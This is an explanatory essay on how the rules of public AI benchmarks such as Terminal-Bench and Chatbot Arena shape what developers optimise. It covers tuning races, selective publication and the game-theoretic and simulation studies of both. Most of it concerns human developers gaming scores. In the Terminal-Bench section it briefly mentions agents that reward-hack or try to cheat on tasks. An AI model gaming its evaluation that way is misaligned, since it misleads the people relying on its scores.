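# How the rules of public AI benchmarks shape what submitters optimise

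## What a benchmark consists of and what submitters gain from a high score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The operator, the organisation that writes the rules and publishes the results, usually keeps a public ranking of systems by score, called a leaderboard. The definition in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) adds that a benchmark represents some wider ability and that a community of researchers has typically chosen it as a common basis for comparison. For example, a set of arithmetic questions becomes a test of "mathematical reasoning" only once enough people agree to treat it as one.

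Benchmarks have steered money and research for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 test of speech transcription by DARPA, the American military's research agency, in which the best AI of the day could not beat simple statistical methods. That result helped cause a long shortage of funding. In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, and set off the boom in deep learning. A high rank now brings customers, investors and attention to submitters, the companies, start-ups, academic groups and competition teams that enter systems for scoring. An operator's rules therefore also influence what submitters work on.

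### From a task to a launch announcement

Terminal-Bench tests how well AI agents (models that use software tools to work through a job step by step) do technical work at a computer's command line. Stanford University and the Laude Institute led the first release in May 2025. Version 4.0, released in August 2026, has 66 tasks, according to *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a page by Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's corporate supporters. Before a task is added, human reviewers and AI judges read it, and agents attempt it, including some that try to cheat, according to Terminal-Bench. Scores depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Anthropic's model Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0, which the team had deliberately made harder.

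A language model by itself only produces text. To be tested on work in a terminal, it needs a harness, which is software that presents tasks, manages memory and tools, and collects answers. On Terminal-Bench, a program called Harbor sets up each task and records the outcome, while an agent program such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code passes the model's commands to the terminal and returns the results. A score therefore measures the model and agent together. On version 2.1, OpenAI reported 88.0% for its model GPT-5.5, but Anthropic got about 81% when it ran the same model in a different harness, as R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) noted.

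In version 4.0 the agent has up to eight hours per task. Its answer is the files it leaves behind, such as repaired source code, a database snapshot, a formal proof or a musical score. Harbor copies these files into a separate environment that the agent can't access, where a program checks whether the attempt passes. This separation blocks many kinds of reward hacking, in which a model earns credit through a loophole instead of the ability the task is meant to test.

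The scoring rule is simple. With five trials on each of 66 tasks,

score = passed trials / (66 × 5),

so 58.2% corresponds to 192 passes in 330 trials.

For the version 2.1 leaderboard, Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard* tells submitters to run every task at least five times with the standard time and hardware limits, upload the records, and name the agent, the model and the organisations behind them. Software checks that the records are complete. A language model then examines the full records of what the agent did during each task (the trajectories), and administrators decide whether to publish the result. Uploads are private by default, and Harbor makes them public once they enter the review queue, so submitters can learn their score before deciding whether to enter.

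OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, contains about forty scores, including 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, in tables that follow customers' endorsements and the price list. According to a note, each score is the highest the model achieved at any reasoning-effort setting, and the product on sale may behave slightly differently from the version tested. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists almost the same score, 58.2%, but also gives a margin of error of 2.8 points, the name of the agent (Codex) and the cost of the run, about $3,300.

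Those details affect the comparison a buyer is likely to make. Astra leads Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points in OpenAI's table but by 0.3 on the leaderboard. Both gaps are smaller than the leaderboard's margins of error for the two models, so neither is good evidence that Astra is better at this work. The Next Web (2026) reported OpenAI's figures the following day. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that flaws in benchmarks matter because the results spread far beyond the conditions that produced them.

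Astra soon lost first place to Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which was released on 22 September and scored 64.8% on the same leaderboard. More recently, Kimi K3.1 Pro was in first place on Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0* with 67.2%. Much of a score's publicity value probably comes in the first few days.

### Submitters, operators and their rewards

AI companies gain from high scores mainly through sales and investment. Eriksson and colleagues describe benchmarks as part of corporate marketing, used to attract customers and investors and to show a product beating its competitors. They cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score well on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) reports that leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption. The correlation is limited evidence that rank itself increases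 adoption, since better models would presumably sell better even without rankings.

A start-up can use a leaderboard to compare itself with much larger firms. Factory sells a coding agent called Droid, and *Terminal Bench* (2025), a page in its documentation, lists Droid first at 63.1%, ahead of OpenAI's Codex at 60.4% and Anthropic's Claude Code at 40.1%.

Academic groups compete for publication. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes benchmarks as the "iron rule" of machine learning, because researchers justify new methods largely by their scores. In the literature Eriksson and colleagues reviewed, researchers repeatedly complain that this makes it hard to publish a method that explains more but scores lower. Teams in competitions on platforms such as Kaggle work for prize money and the reputation that comes with a high ranking.

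Benchmark operators vary too. Terminal-Bench is an open community project with academic and non-profit roots, and its team funds leaderboard runs with grants from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, some of which have models on the leaderboard. Research institutes also publish rankings. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page, for example, takes its data from the project's leaderboard and lists the best agent for each model. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI are commercial evaluators. AI companies also act as operators when they write internal tests and publish the results beside their public benchmark scores.

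Operators may also adopt a benchmark because companies already report it. Vals AI, for example, adopted an earlier version of Terminal-Bench partly because model developers were reporting it increasingly often. This can reinforce itself. Once operators add a benchmark that companies report, the next company looks odd if it leaves the score out.

### Relying on scores that people distrust

These rewards last only if people use the scores. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about how they choose language models. All were students or postdocs, and three worked in natural language processing (NLP). Seven knew that developers can tune a model to a fixed benchmark. All eight distrusted leaderboard rankings but still used them as rough guides, and one compared a ranking to a "prior" that limits the search.

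This reliance looks weaker in the rest of the paper than the headline suggests. Five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and only three described using them to filter models. The authors' tally records six people, not eight, as both distrusting and using leaderboards. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from peers. Rankings may reach many users through colleagues who have looked at them, but the authors did not trace this in the interviews. The participants came from one Canadian university and the authors' contacts, and none were corporate buyers.

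The interviews are more specific about publication, though the numbers are just as small. All three NLP researchers said that reviewers expect a comparison with the top-scoring models, so an academic may have to compete on a leaderboard they consider unreliable. The researchers in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported no such pressure. Reviewers had asked one participant why a paper did not use a larger model, when the group lacked the computers to run one.

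Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024. They identify an "incentive gap" between three groups that use the same scores. Academic researchers may care mostly about developing methods, companies respond to economic incentives, and regulators need to know whether a system is useful in practice and what harm it might do. The European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

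The same review reports a conflict between careful evaluation and the release of new models, since submitters gain little by exposing the weaknesses of a test on which they do well. Outsiders often cannot expose those weaknesses themselves. Of 24 leading language-model benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues examined in 2024, only four came with scripts for reproducing the results. However, Eriksson and colleagues selected works whose main subject was a problem with benchmarking, and found them largely by following citations from one critical paper, so their review covers the complaints well but is weak evidence of how common the problems are.

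### When the score and the ability come apart

Latent quality is how good a system is at the work a benchmark stands for, as distinct from its score. Benchmarks exist because nobody can observe latent quality directly. Researchers have built game-theoretic models of how developers tune their systems, to work out whether competition leaves systems ranked by latent quality. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) summarises one such model, by Chen and colleagues.

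The usual reason to doubt benchmark scores is Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". When nobody is aiming at a score, it tends to rise because the underlying ability has improved. Once submitters benefit from the score itself, they look for the easiest way to raise it, and some easy ways don't improve the ability. Effort that raises the score more than it raises usefulness is called benchmark-specific tuning, or informally "benchmaxxing". Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, observes that raising scores is expensive, but that developers have a much clearer idea of how to do it than of how to build meaningful new tests.

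People often call any score increase they distrust "gaming", but it helps to distinguish between real improvement, legitimate adaptation to the test's format, and inflation.

Real improvement means that the system has become better at the work, so users benefit on jobs that appear in no benchmark.

Adaptation to the format means that the system handles the conventions of the test better. When the Terminal-Bench team ran Anthropic's Sonnet 5 on version 4.0, the model sometimes failed because it exceeded its limit on output length, and the team had left off a setting that might have helped. Fixing such a problem would not make Sonnet 5 better at programming, but the score would reflect the model's ability more fairly. Adaptation can also carry over into the product. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid needless test files and unrelated changes. Codex contains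 a similar instruction, so OpenAI's customers get much the same behaviour.

Inflation is a rise in score with no matching gain for users. The most obvious form is training a model on the evaluation data itself. A milder form, which *The Benchmark Trap* discusses in connection with the coding benchmark SWE-bench, is choosing training examples that closely resemble the test's. Inflation can also be unintentional. Eriksson and colleagues recount a 2019 finding by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues about a model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays but had actually learned to detect the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them. Its performance fell by more than 20% once the researchers removed the images with drains.

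Several of these causes can contribute to one result. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. Because the models might already have been exposed to those flaws, OpenAI built a second test from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. The scores may have dropped because the original ones were inflated or because the newer flaws were harder to exploit, and the two sets of scores alone are not enough to tell which. But Astra's large lead on the newer flaws is hard to explain without some real improvement.

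The overall amount of score inflation remains uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested for it by splitting benchmarks into those on which a leading AI company had published a score and those on which none had, estimating models' abilities from each group, and comparing the difference with the differences that random splits produce. The difference was not much larger than chance would give, so there was no statistically significant evidence that developers tune for the benchmarks they report. The test is fairly insensitive, because a single company's report puts a benchmark in the reported group for every model, and tuning that raises scores equally in both groups would not be detected. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every published score is inflated.

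*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) treats Goodhart's law as a warning against putting statistical measurements under competitive pressure. Statisticians advised researchers to lock test data in a vault, but machine-learning researchers put it on the internet and competed over it for years. Given Goodhart's law, Hardt writes, benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did."

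A score may be good enough for one purpose but not for another. Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that a benchmark can guide progress without certifying that a system is ready for use. Whether it does either depends a good deal on its rules: who may enter and how often, how answers earn points, who supplies the harness, how much a run may cost, and which tasks stay hidden. To assess a rule, we need to know what behaviour it rewards and when that behaviour also helps the people who use the system.

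## Why competing developers tune for the test

Developers have a reason to tune for a benchmark even when doing so helps no user, because a rival who tunes can overtake them in the ranking. Suppose lab A's model has a latent quality of 70, lab B's has 68, and an untuned model's score equals its latent quality. Each unit of benchmark-specific tuning adds 3 points to a model's score and subtracts 1 from the lab's payoff. First place adds 5 to the payoff, and second place adds nothing.

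If neither lab tunes, A wins. But B can take first place by spending 1, and A can then take it back by spending 1 as well:

| Move | A's tuning | B's tuning | A's score | B's score | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 70 | 68 | A |
| B tunes | 0 | 1 | 70 | 71 | B |
| A replies | 1 | 1 | 73 | 71 | A |
| B replies | 1 | 2 | 73 | 74 | B |
| A replies | 2 | 2 | 76 | 74 | A |
| B replies | 2 | 3 | 76 | 77 | B |
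| A replies | 3 | 3 | 79 | 77 | A |
| B replies | 3 | 4 | 79 | 80 | B |
| A replies | 4 | 4 | 82 | 80 | A |
| B drops out | 4 | 0 | 82 | 68 | A |
| A cuts back | 0 | 0 | 70 | 68 | A |

With both labs at four units, B would need a fifth to regain the lead, but its tuning would then cost as much as the prize, so B drops out. A is now spending 4 on a lead it would have anyway, so it cuts back to zero, and B can then retake the lead by spending 1. No pair of choices is stable, because in every row at least one lab would do better by changing its tuning.

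The two labs have each spent four units, a total of eight, competing for a prize worth five. Both scores are 12 points higher than at the start, and the models rank in the same order as before. The worse model was in first place in four of the ten different positions along the way.

The labs could also choose at random. If each picks anything from 0 to 4 units with equal probability, neither can raise its average payoff by choosing differently. Game theorists call this a mixed-strategy equilibrium. It doesn't help a buyer much, since B still comes first 40% of the time.

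### When overtaking pays

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, study a general version of this contest. A benchmark designer moves first and decides how to test the models. Several developers then choose, all at once, how much to tune. Each developer's payoff is

payoff = R(rank) − c(e),

where R(rank) is the reward for its place on the leaderboard, e is the amount of tuning and c(e) is what the tuning costs. The developers know one another's latent quality, but the designer doesn't.

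The central theorem concerns equilibria in which every developer makes a definite choice instead of a random one. In any such equilibrium, the scores must rank the models by latent quality, because a better model needs less tuning than a worse one to reach a given score. The developer in last place therefore gains nothing from tuning and stops. The developer just above can then stop too without losing its place, and the same reasoning applies to each developer up to the top. So in the only possible equilibrium of this kind, nobody tunes.

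That outcome is stable only if no developer gains by tuning. If the extra reward for moving up one place outweighs the least effort needed to tune a model past the one directly above it, the developer will tune, and there is no equilibrium. One such pair of neighbours on the leaderboard is enough. In the worked contest, the effort of overtaking is 1 and the extra reward is 5. If B's latent quality were 50, it would need seven units of tuning to pass A, and the reward would be too small for B's developer to try.

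The paper's abstract omits this condition and presents the lack of an equilibrium as a general feature of current benchmarks. Whether a real leaderboard meets the condition depends on how much a higher place is worth, which Chen and colleagues assume rather than measure. They expect the condition to hold where scores are close together, as they can be on old benchmarks that most leading models have nearly solved and on new ones where every model does badly. It may also hold on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 are 0.3 points apart.

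The temptation to tune for the test also depends on how rewards vary with rank. It is concentrated at the top if only first place is rewarded, and around tenth place if the first ten are rewarded equally. Rewards that fall gradually with rank leave less to gain from moving up any single place. Customers, investors and journalists set most of these rewards, so a benchmark operator has limited control over them. Still, listing statistically tied models as equals might make it less worthwhile to tune for a fraction of a point.

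### Training on the test task

Much of the tuning in these models breaks no rule. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" to mean any practice that brings knowledge of the evaluation tasks into training. A developer might add question-and-answer examples to a model's early training data, or choose the data mixture that scores best on popular benchmarks. This differs from contamination, in which the test questions or answers themselves get into the training data.

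Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants) on two benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school-level maths problems). For the same amount of training computation, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same task-related data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks and 600,000 maths problems. Afterwards, the newer models' lead was about half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant.

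The researchers also reproduced the gap on purpose. They trained some copies of the older models on the task data, which raised their scores by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When they then gave all the copies the same training, the gap almost disappeared.

Another experiment makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage when the researchers measured which answer a model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the text. The newer models did better once the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, with all the options listed, so they had apparently improved at multiple choice.

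These results may help explain why *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found no significant sign of tuning for reported benchmarks, since practice at multiple choice would raise scores on unreported benchmarks too. It is hard to say how large the effect is today, because the 56 models are old and the leading benchmarks now rely much less on multiple choice.

### Giving every model the same preparation

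If developers prepare their models unequally, a benchmark's operator could give every model the same task-specific training before scoring it. Chen and colleagues call this procedure tune-before-test.

Equal training doesn't remove the incentive to tune unless further training brings diminishing returns. In the worked contest, four free units for each lab would lift the scores to 82 and 80, and B could still overtake A at a cost of 1. If each further unit added only 0.3 points, B would need seven more to pass A, at a cost of 7 for a prize of 5, so it wouldn't tune further. Chen and colleagues prove that more shared training never makes overtaking easier. Once there is enough to deter every developer from further tuning, the ranking follows latent quality.

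The proof assumes that a better model scores higher when models are equally prepared, and that extra training helps less and less, with each model's score levelling off. It also assumes that the extra training a weaker model needs to match a stronger one does not shrink as the target score rises, and that the cost of tuning grows at least in proportion to the amount of tuning.

Chen and colleagues used Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models to check the assumptions about training, with model size as a stand-in for latent quality. They trained models of different sizes on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and fitted a curve to each model's progress. With no shared training, 18 extra steps of eight examples each were enough for one model to pass the next. After 3,000 shared steps, changing the ranking would have taken at least 384,668 extra steps.

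That second number is calculated from the fitted curves, and small errors in a curve change it a lot when the score has almost stopped rising. Even if it were ten times too high, overtaking would still have become much harder. A more serious limitation is that all the models came from one family. This makes size a reasonable measure of quality, but it removes the differences in training data between companies, which are a large part of the problem on real leaderboards.

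In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the same idea more broadly, to 61 open models from six families on 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, to measure how closely the benchmarks agreed. The average rose from 0.52 before the shared training to 0.76 afterwards. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time before the training and 88% afterwards. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

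Rankings would agree like this if one underlying quality explained all the scores. But most of the 24 benchmarks are multiple choice, so the rankings might also agree because the shared training measures something narrower, such as how well a model learns from short question-and-answer examples.

Tune-before-test would be hard to apply to the leaderboards that get the most attention. The operator has to train each model, but companies usually sell access to their best models without releasing the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A company could offer a training service, but the operator would have to trust that every company's service worked equally well.

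The operator also needs suitable training data. Zhang and colleagues considered only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, whereas Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks in total. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning version of the method that needs no separate training data and gives similar results on two maths benchmarks. This version would solve the data problem, but the operator would still need access to the model to train it.

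Shared training also takes a lot of computing. Zhang and colleagues needed 4,392 training runs to produce 1,464 tuned models, one for each combination of model and benchmark, because they tried three training settings for each. They left out models with more than 14 billion parameters to save computing. Chen and colleagues suggest that much less shared training might be enough to deter tuning. In one example, they suppose that moving up a place is worth 1,000 steps of effort, and estimate that about four shared steps would stabilise even the most difficult pair of models. An operator would need to test so small a number on models from different companies before relying on it.

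Even if all this worked, a tune-before-test ranking would show how good a model could become with further training. That is useful to buyers who plan to train a model on their own data, but many others will use it as sold and want to know how good it is now. Some of the preparation that tune-before-test cancels out is useful to them.

### Creative and mechanical effort

Chen and colleagues treat a model's quality as fixed, so the only way to move up is to tune. In reality a developer can also try to build a better model. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests*, include both options. A contestant's expected score is

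ν(a, θ) + ξ(b),

where a is creative effort, b is mechanical effort and θ is the contestant's skill. Creative effort produces ideas that are useful beyond the contest, and it raises the score more for a skilled contestant. Mechanical effort, such as trying many settings of a standard method, raises the score equally for everyone, and the organiser gains nothing from it. The organiser sees only the score.

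The winning entry in a Kaggle contest to predict heart disease combined what Qiu and colleagues classify as creative and mechanical work. For the creative part, the winner adapted a kind of neural network usually used to compress images so that it produced new variables from patients' records. The winner also ran a standard program that automatically tries combinations of existing variables, which is the mechanical part.

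Some routine tuning is normal, so the paper uses as its baseline the effort the same person would make with no rivals or prizes, caring only about the benefits of a good score, such as a better reputation. It defines benchmark hacking as doing more mechanical work than in this baseline but no more creative work.

Their main result is that only contestants below a certain level of skill hack. For a weak contestant, even the first hour of creative work adds less to the score than another hour of tuning, so any extra effort made for a prize goes into tuning. A stronger contestant reaches a point where another hour of creative work adds as much to the score as another hour of tuning, and puts the extra effort into both.

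The definition allows a strong contestant to do much more mechanical work than in the baseline, as long as creative work increases too. The organiser gets a better model, but part of the gain in its score still comes from tuning.

Qiu and colleagues also find that steeper prizes, with larger steps between places, reduce the number of contestants who hack. This appears to contradict Chen and colleagues, in whose model a large step between neighbouring places sets off the tuning race. But Chen's model treats quality as fixed, so a bigger prize can only increase tuning, whereas developers in Qiu's model can improve quality, so a bigger prize also leads to some real progress. Chen's model therefore probably better describes the last weeks before a launch, and Qiu's the longer period in which a company decides what research to do. Even in Qiu's model, steeper prizes make the weakest contestants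 tune more.

The paper tests its predictions on 26 Kaggle contests and reports that the data support them. Effort couldn't be observed directly, so the paper treats a steady rise in a contestant's scores as a sign of creative work and erratic scores as a sign of mechanical work. That is a weak measure, since careful tuning can also produce a steady rise and a creative idea can fail several times before it works. A revised version instead analyses about 1,500 of the contestants' programs and counts the creative and mechanical techniques in each. It also adds AI tools with which mechanical work takes less effort. In this version, organisers need larger and steeper prizes to keep contestants doing creative work, even though the contest as a whole has become easier.

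### Which questions deserve weight

Benchmarks usually give every question the same weight, which also shapes where developers put their effort. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, model a designer who chooses the weights and a single lab that responds to them. If y is the list of results on each item and v is the list of weights, the score is

s = v·y,

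meaning that each result is multiplied by its weight and the products are added up. The lab spends effort on activities such as collecting more training data, up to the point where a little more effort would cost as much as it adds to the score. The average performance that results is Mv. The table of numbers M records how cheaply the lab can improve each item, and also how far work on one item improves others.

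Suppose a benchmark has two unrelated items. One is easy to improve, with a value of 4 in M, but each point of progress is worth only 0.2 to society. The other is harder to improve, with a value of 1, and each point is worth 1. If both have a weight of 1, the lab improves the easy item by 4 points and the hard one by 1. This progress is worth 0.2 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 1.8, less than the 2.5 that the effort is worth in the model, so society would have been better off without the benchmark.

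If the weights instead equal what the items are worth, 0.2 and 1, the lab improves the easy item by only 0.8 points and the hard one still by 1. This progress is worth 1.16 and takes 0.58 in effort. The easy item should get less weight because progress on it is worth little, and at equal weights the lab would put a lot of effort into it because it is easy to improve.

Ease of improvement is not a fault in itself. Once results are noisy, it is a reason for more weight. For unrelated items, the best weight is

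worth / (1 + risk aversion × noise / ease).

A risk-averse lab is reluctant to invest in an item where luck may hide its progress, and the designer has to allow for that reluctance when setting the weights. If risk aversion times noise equals 1 for both items in the example, the best weights are 0.16 for the easy item and 0.5 for the hard one, which are a fifth and a half lower, respectively, than they would be without noise. The easy item still gets the smaller weight because it was worth much less to begin with.

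Haupt and colleagues then estimated worth, ease and noise for the questions in OLMES, a standard collection of benchmarks. They based worth on a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they would like AI to automate or help with. Few questions related to work that the respondents wanted AI to improve, especially in the maths benchmarks. Training on example answers was the easiest way to raise performance on about half of the questions, while more of the initial, general training was the easiest way for only 14%. An equally weighted average may therefore steer labs towards whatever example answers can teach.

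The practical results are more tentative than the theory. The paper uses workers' preferences as one possible standard and acknowledges that this ignores consumers, scientists and safety. Maths ability also helps with many other tasks, so a maths question could be valuable in ways that a survey of workers would largely miss. The estimates of ease and noise come from models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, so they may not hold for the leading systems.

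### Scores and satisfaction in a simulated market

A mathematical model of the market soon becomes unmanageable once it includes funders, regulators and the press. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, October 2026) simulates such a market, with six AI companies, 51 groups of customers, four types of funder, a regulator, a benchmark operator and a news outlet. In some runs language models make the strategic decisions for the companies, the funders and the regulator, and in others fixed rules do.

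Each company has abilities in six areas: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work. A benchmark's score is a weighted sum of these abilities plus some noise, and customers' satisfaction is a sum with different weights, based on what they need. In each of 40 rounds, companies see how they scored, update their guesses about what the benchmarks reward and decide where to invest. The gap between score and satisfaction is

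gap = published score − satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match the benchmark.

Dave and colleagues identify two conditions that together produce the gap. The benchmark's weights must differ from what customers need, and companies must discover that investing for the benchmark raises scores faster than investing for customers does. This can happen without anyone cheating or intending to mislead, because a company may just be following the clearest signal it has.

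Hidden tests then replaced the public ones. With language models making the decisions, the gap shrank on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened on 3. One of those 3 was a clinical reasoning benchmark whose public version mainly rewarded knowledge. The hidden version shifted some credit to general reasoning, where the companies were stronger because most other benchmarks rewarded it. Scores rose, although the models were no better at meeting users' needs.

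In the simulation, hidden tests reward a slightly different mix of abilities from public ones. The consistent pattern disappeared in a version where the hidden tests kept the public mix, as they would if their questions were drawn at random from the same pool. The simulation therefore doesn't show that secrecy itself can backfire. It is better read as a warning to operators who write a hidden test and assume that it measures the same thing as the public one.

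Most of the change came from applying the new weights to the same abilities. This rescoring accounted for 93–96% of the change in the runs with fixed rules, so very little came from companies changing their behaviour. The researchers also chose the benchmarks' weights and the customers' needs. When they measured satisfaction only for customers who cared most about safety, the direction of the change reversed for four benchmarks. They describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and nobody has yet tested this hypothesis on a real leaderboard.

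### How well the assumptions fit real developers

Diminishing returns are the best-supported assumption in these models. They appeared in the Qwen experiments, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer language models, which had probably already seen more task-related data, gained less from the extra training. It is also realistic to assume that developers know more than operators do about how they prepared their language models.

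Tuning often has some value to users. If a developer fixes the output limit that made Sonnet 5 fail some Terminal-Bench tasks, customers with long jobs may benefit too. The models assume that tuning is worthless to users, so such a fix counts as waste whenever it is classified as tuning. They therefore probably overstate the harm that competition does.

Developers also know less about their rivals than Chen's model requires. They can test a competitor's current product, but not the model it will release next month. A cautious lab might tune more to protect its position, while another might not bother because it can't tell whether tuning would change its rank. Chance also affects rankings, so when the margin of error is larger than the gap between two models, a little tuning improves the odds of coming first without guaranteeing it. The rewards therefore change less abruptly, which might allow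 a stable outcome in which everyone tunes somewhat. Chen and colleagues leave noise and uncertainty about competitors to future work.

Real labs release models one after another, and a lab may need a new model to respond to a rival's score. Astra led Terminal-Bench 4.0 for less than three weeks before Opus 5.5 passed it, and much of Opus 5.5's development must have taken place before Astra's score was public. The worked contest is therefore more realistic when developers overtake each other than when they cut back or drop out. A lab can't recover money it has already spent on tuning by lowering its score, although it can spend less on the next model.

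In most of these models, developers are ranked on one score or one kind of quality. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* examines how competition can also affect how similar language models become when users' votes decide the ranking. Companies also compete on many benchmarks at once, so a company that is behind on one can draw attention to another. Having several benchmarks makes any single ranking less valuable, so companies have less reason to tune for it, but it also lets them look good more easily by choosing which results to publish.

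## Who may submit, how often, and which results are published

A company can raise its score without building a better model by testing several versions and publishing only the best result. This practice, called selective publication, works because every score depends partly on luck, and the highest-scoring version has usually been luckier than average.

### The luck in a best score

Suppose a company has ten equally good versions of a model, and a benchmark measures each with a standard error (the typical size of the error in a score) of 10 points. The errors cancel out on average, but the highest of the ten scores will be too high by an average of about 15 points, or about 20 points with 27 versions.

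The general rule is

expected excess = standard error × m(N),

where N is the number of versions and m(N) is the average highest value among N random draws from a standard bell curve.

| Versions tested | m(N) | Excess if standard error is 10 | Excess if standard error is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
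| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 | 11.2 |

The first few extra versions matter most. Halving the standard error halves the excess, but takes about four times as much testing.

Real versions differ in quality, so the one with the best score also tends to be a better model. If true quality varies among the versions as much as the measurement error does, the best of ten will score about 22 points above the average version. Half of that lead is luck, so in a second test the chosen version would score about 11 points lower on average, which is still about 11 points above the average version. Customers benefit from the company's choice, but the published score overstates the model's quality because the company used the same measurement to choose it.

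Submitters to Terminal-Bench 2.1 can also see a result before deciding whether to enter it. On a test with 330 trials, as in version 4.0, the score of a model that passes 58% of them has a standard error of at most about 2.7 points between runs. Publishing the best of five runs could therefore add about 3 points, which is more than GPT-6 Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in OpenAI's table or on the leaderboard. Five runs of Astra would cost about $16,500, at about $3,300 each.

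### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The most detailed evidence about selective publication comes from the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors type in a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators turn these votes into a rating for each model. AI companies can also test unreleased models on the site under code names.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the site using records of about 2 million of these contests and data on 243 models from 42 providers. The public records left out private tests, so the researchers wrote a program that joined about 150 contests a day between January and March 2025 and asked the models who made them. They counted 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for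 models that interpret images. The researchers found no private models from academic labs.

Models sometimes misidentify themselves. Several of the operators' own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT, and the researchers had to reassign them. But most of the Meta models named Meta or Llama many times, and the operators did not dispute the count in their reply.

Companies could withdraw a private model, and the operators published no score for it. The researchers could not see what Meta's 27 models scored, so they could not calculate how much luck contributed to Llama 4's rating. (The Llama 4 Maverick version that Meta entered publicly was also one it had customised to appeal to voters, according to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025).)

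The number of votes determines how much luck there can be. For evenly matched models,

standard error ≈ 347 / √votes,

or about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. If Meta's 27 models had been equally good, with 3,000 votes each, the best rating would have been about 13 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues also simulated a more realistic case in which the versions differ. Testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for testing ten. Even the 50-point gain requires the versions' scores to vary with a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than luck would produce after 3,000 votes each. With that many votes, more than 90% of the simulated gain would come from finding a model that voters really prefer.

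The researchers also submitted models to the real site. Two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, made by the AI company Cohere, scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap suggests a real difference but doesn't prove one. The experiments confirm that a second entry can improve a company's best rank, but two pairs of models are too few to measure the typical gain.

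*The Leaderboard Illusion* has 13 authors, eight of whom worked at Cohere or its research lab. Cohere competes with the companies they studied, and in November 2024 it had asked the leaderboard's operators why one of its models appeared in so few contests. The NeurIPS machine-learning conference later published a version of the paper.

### Unequal exposure and data

Companies can also collect data through private models. A company that runs its own models receives every request visitors send to them, so more models bring in more requests. When Cohere went from one private version to three, the share of requests it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

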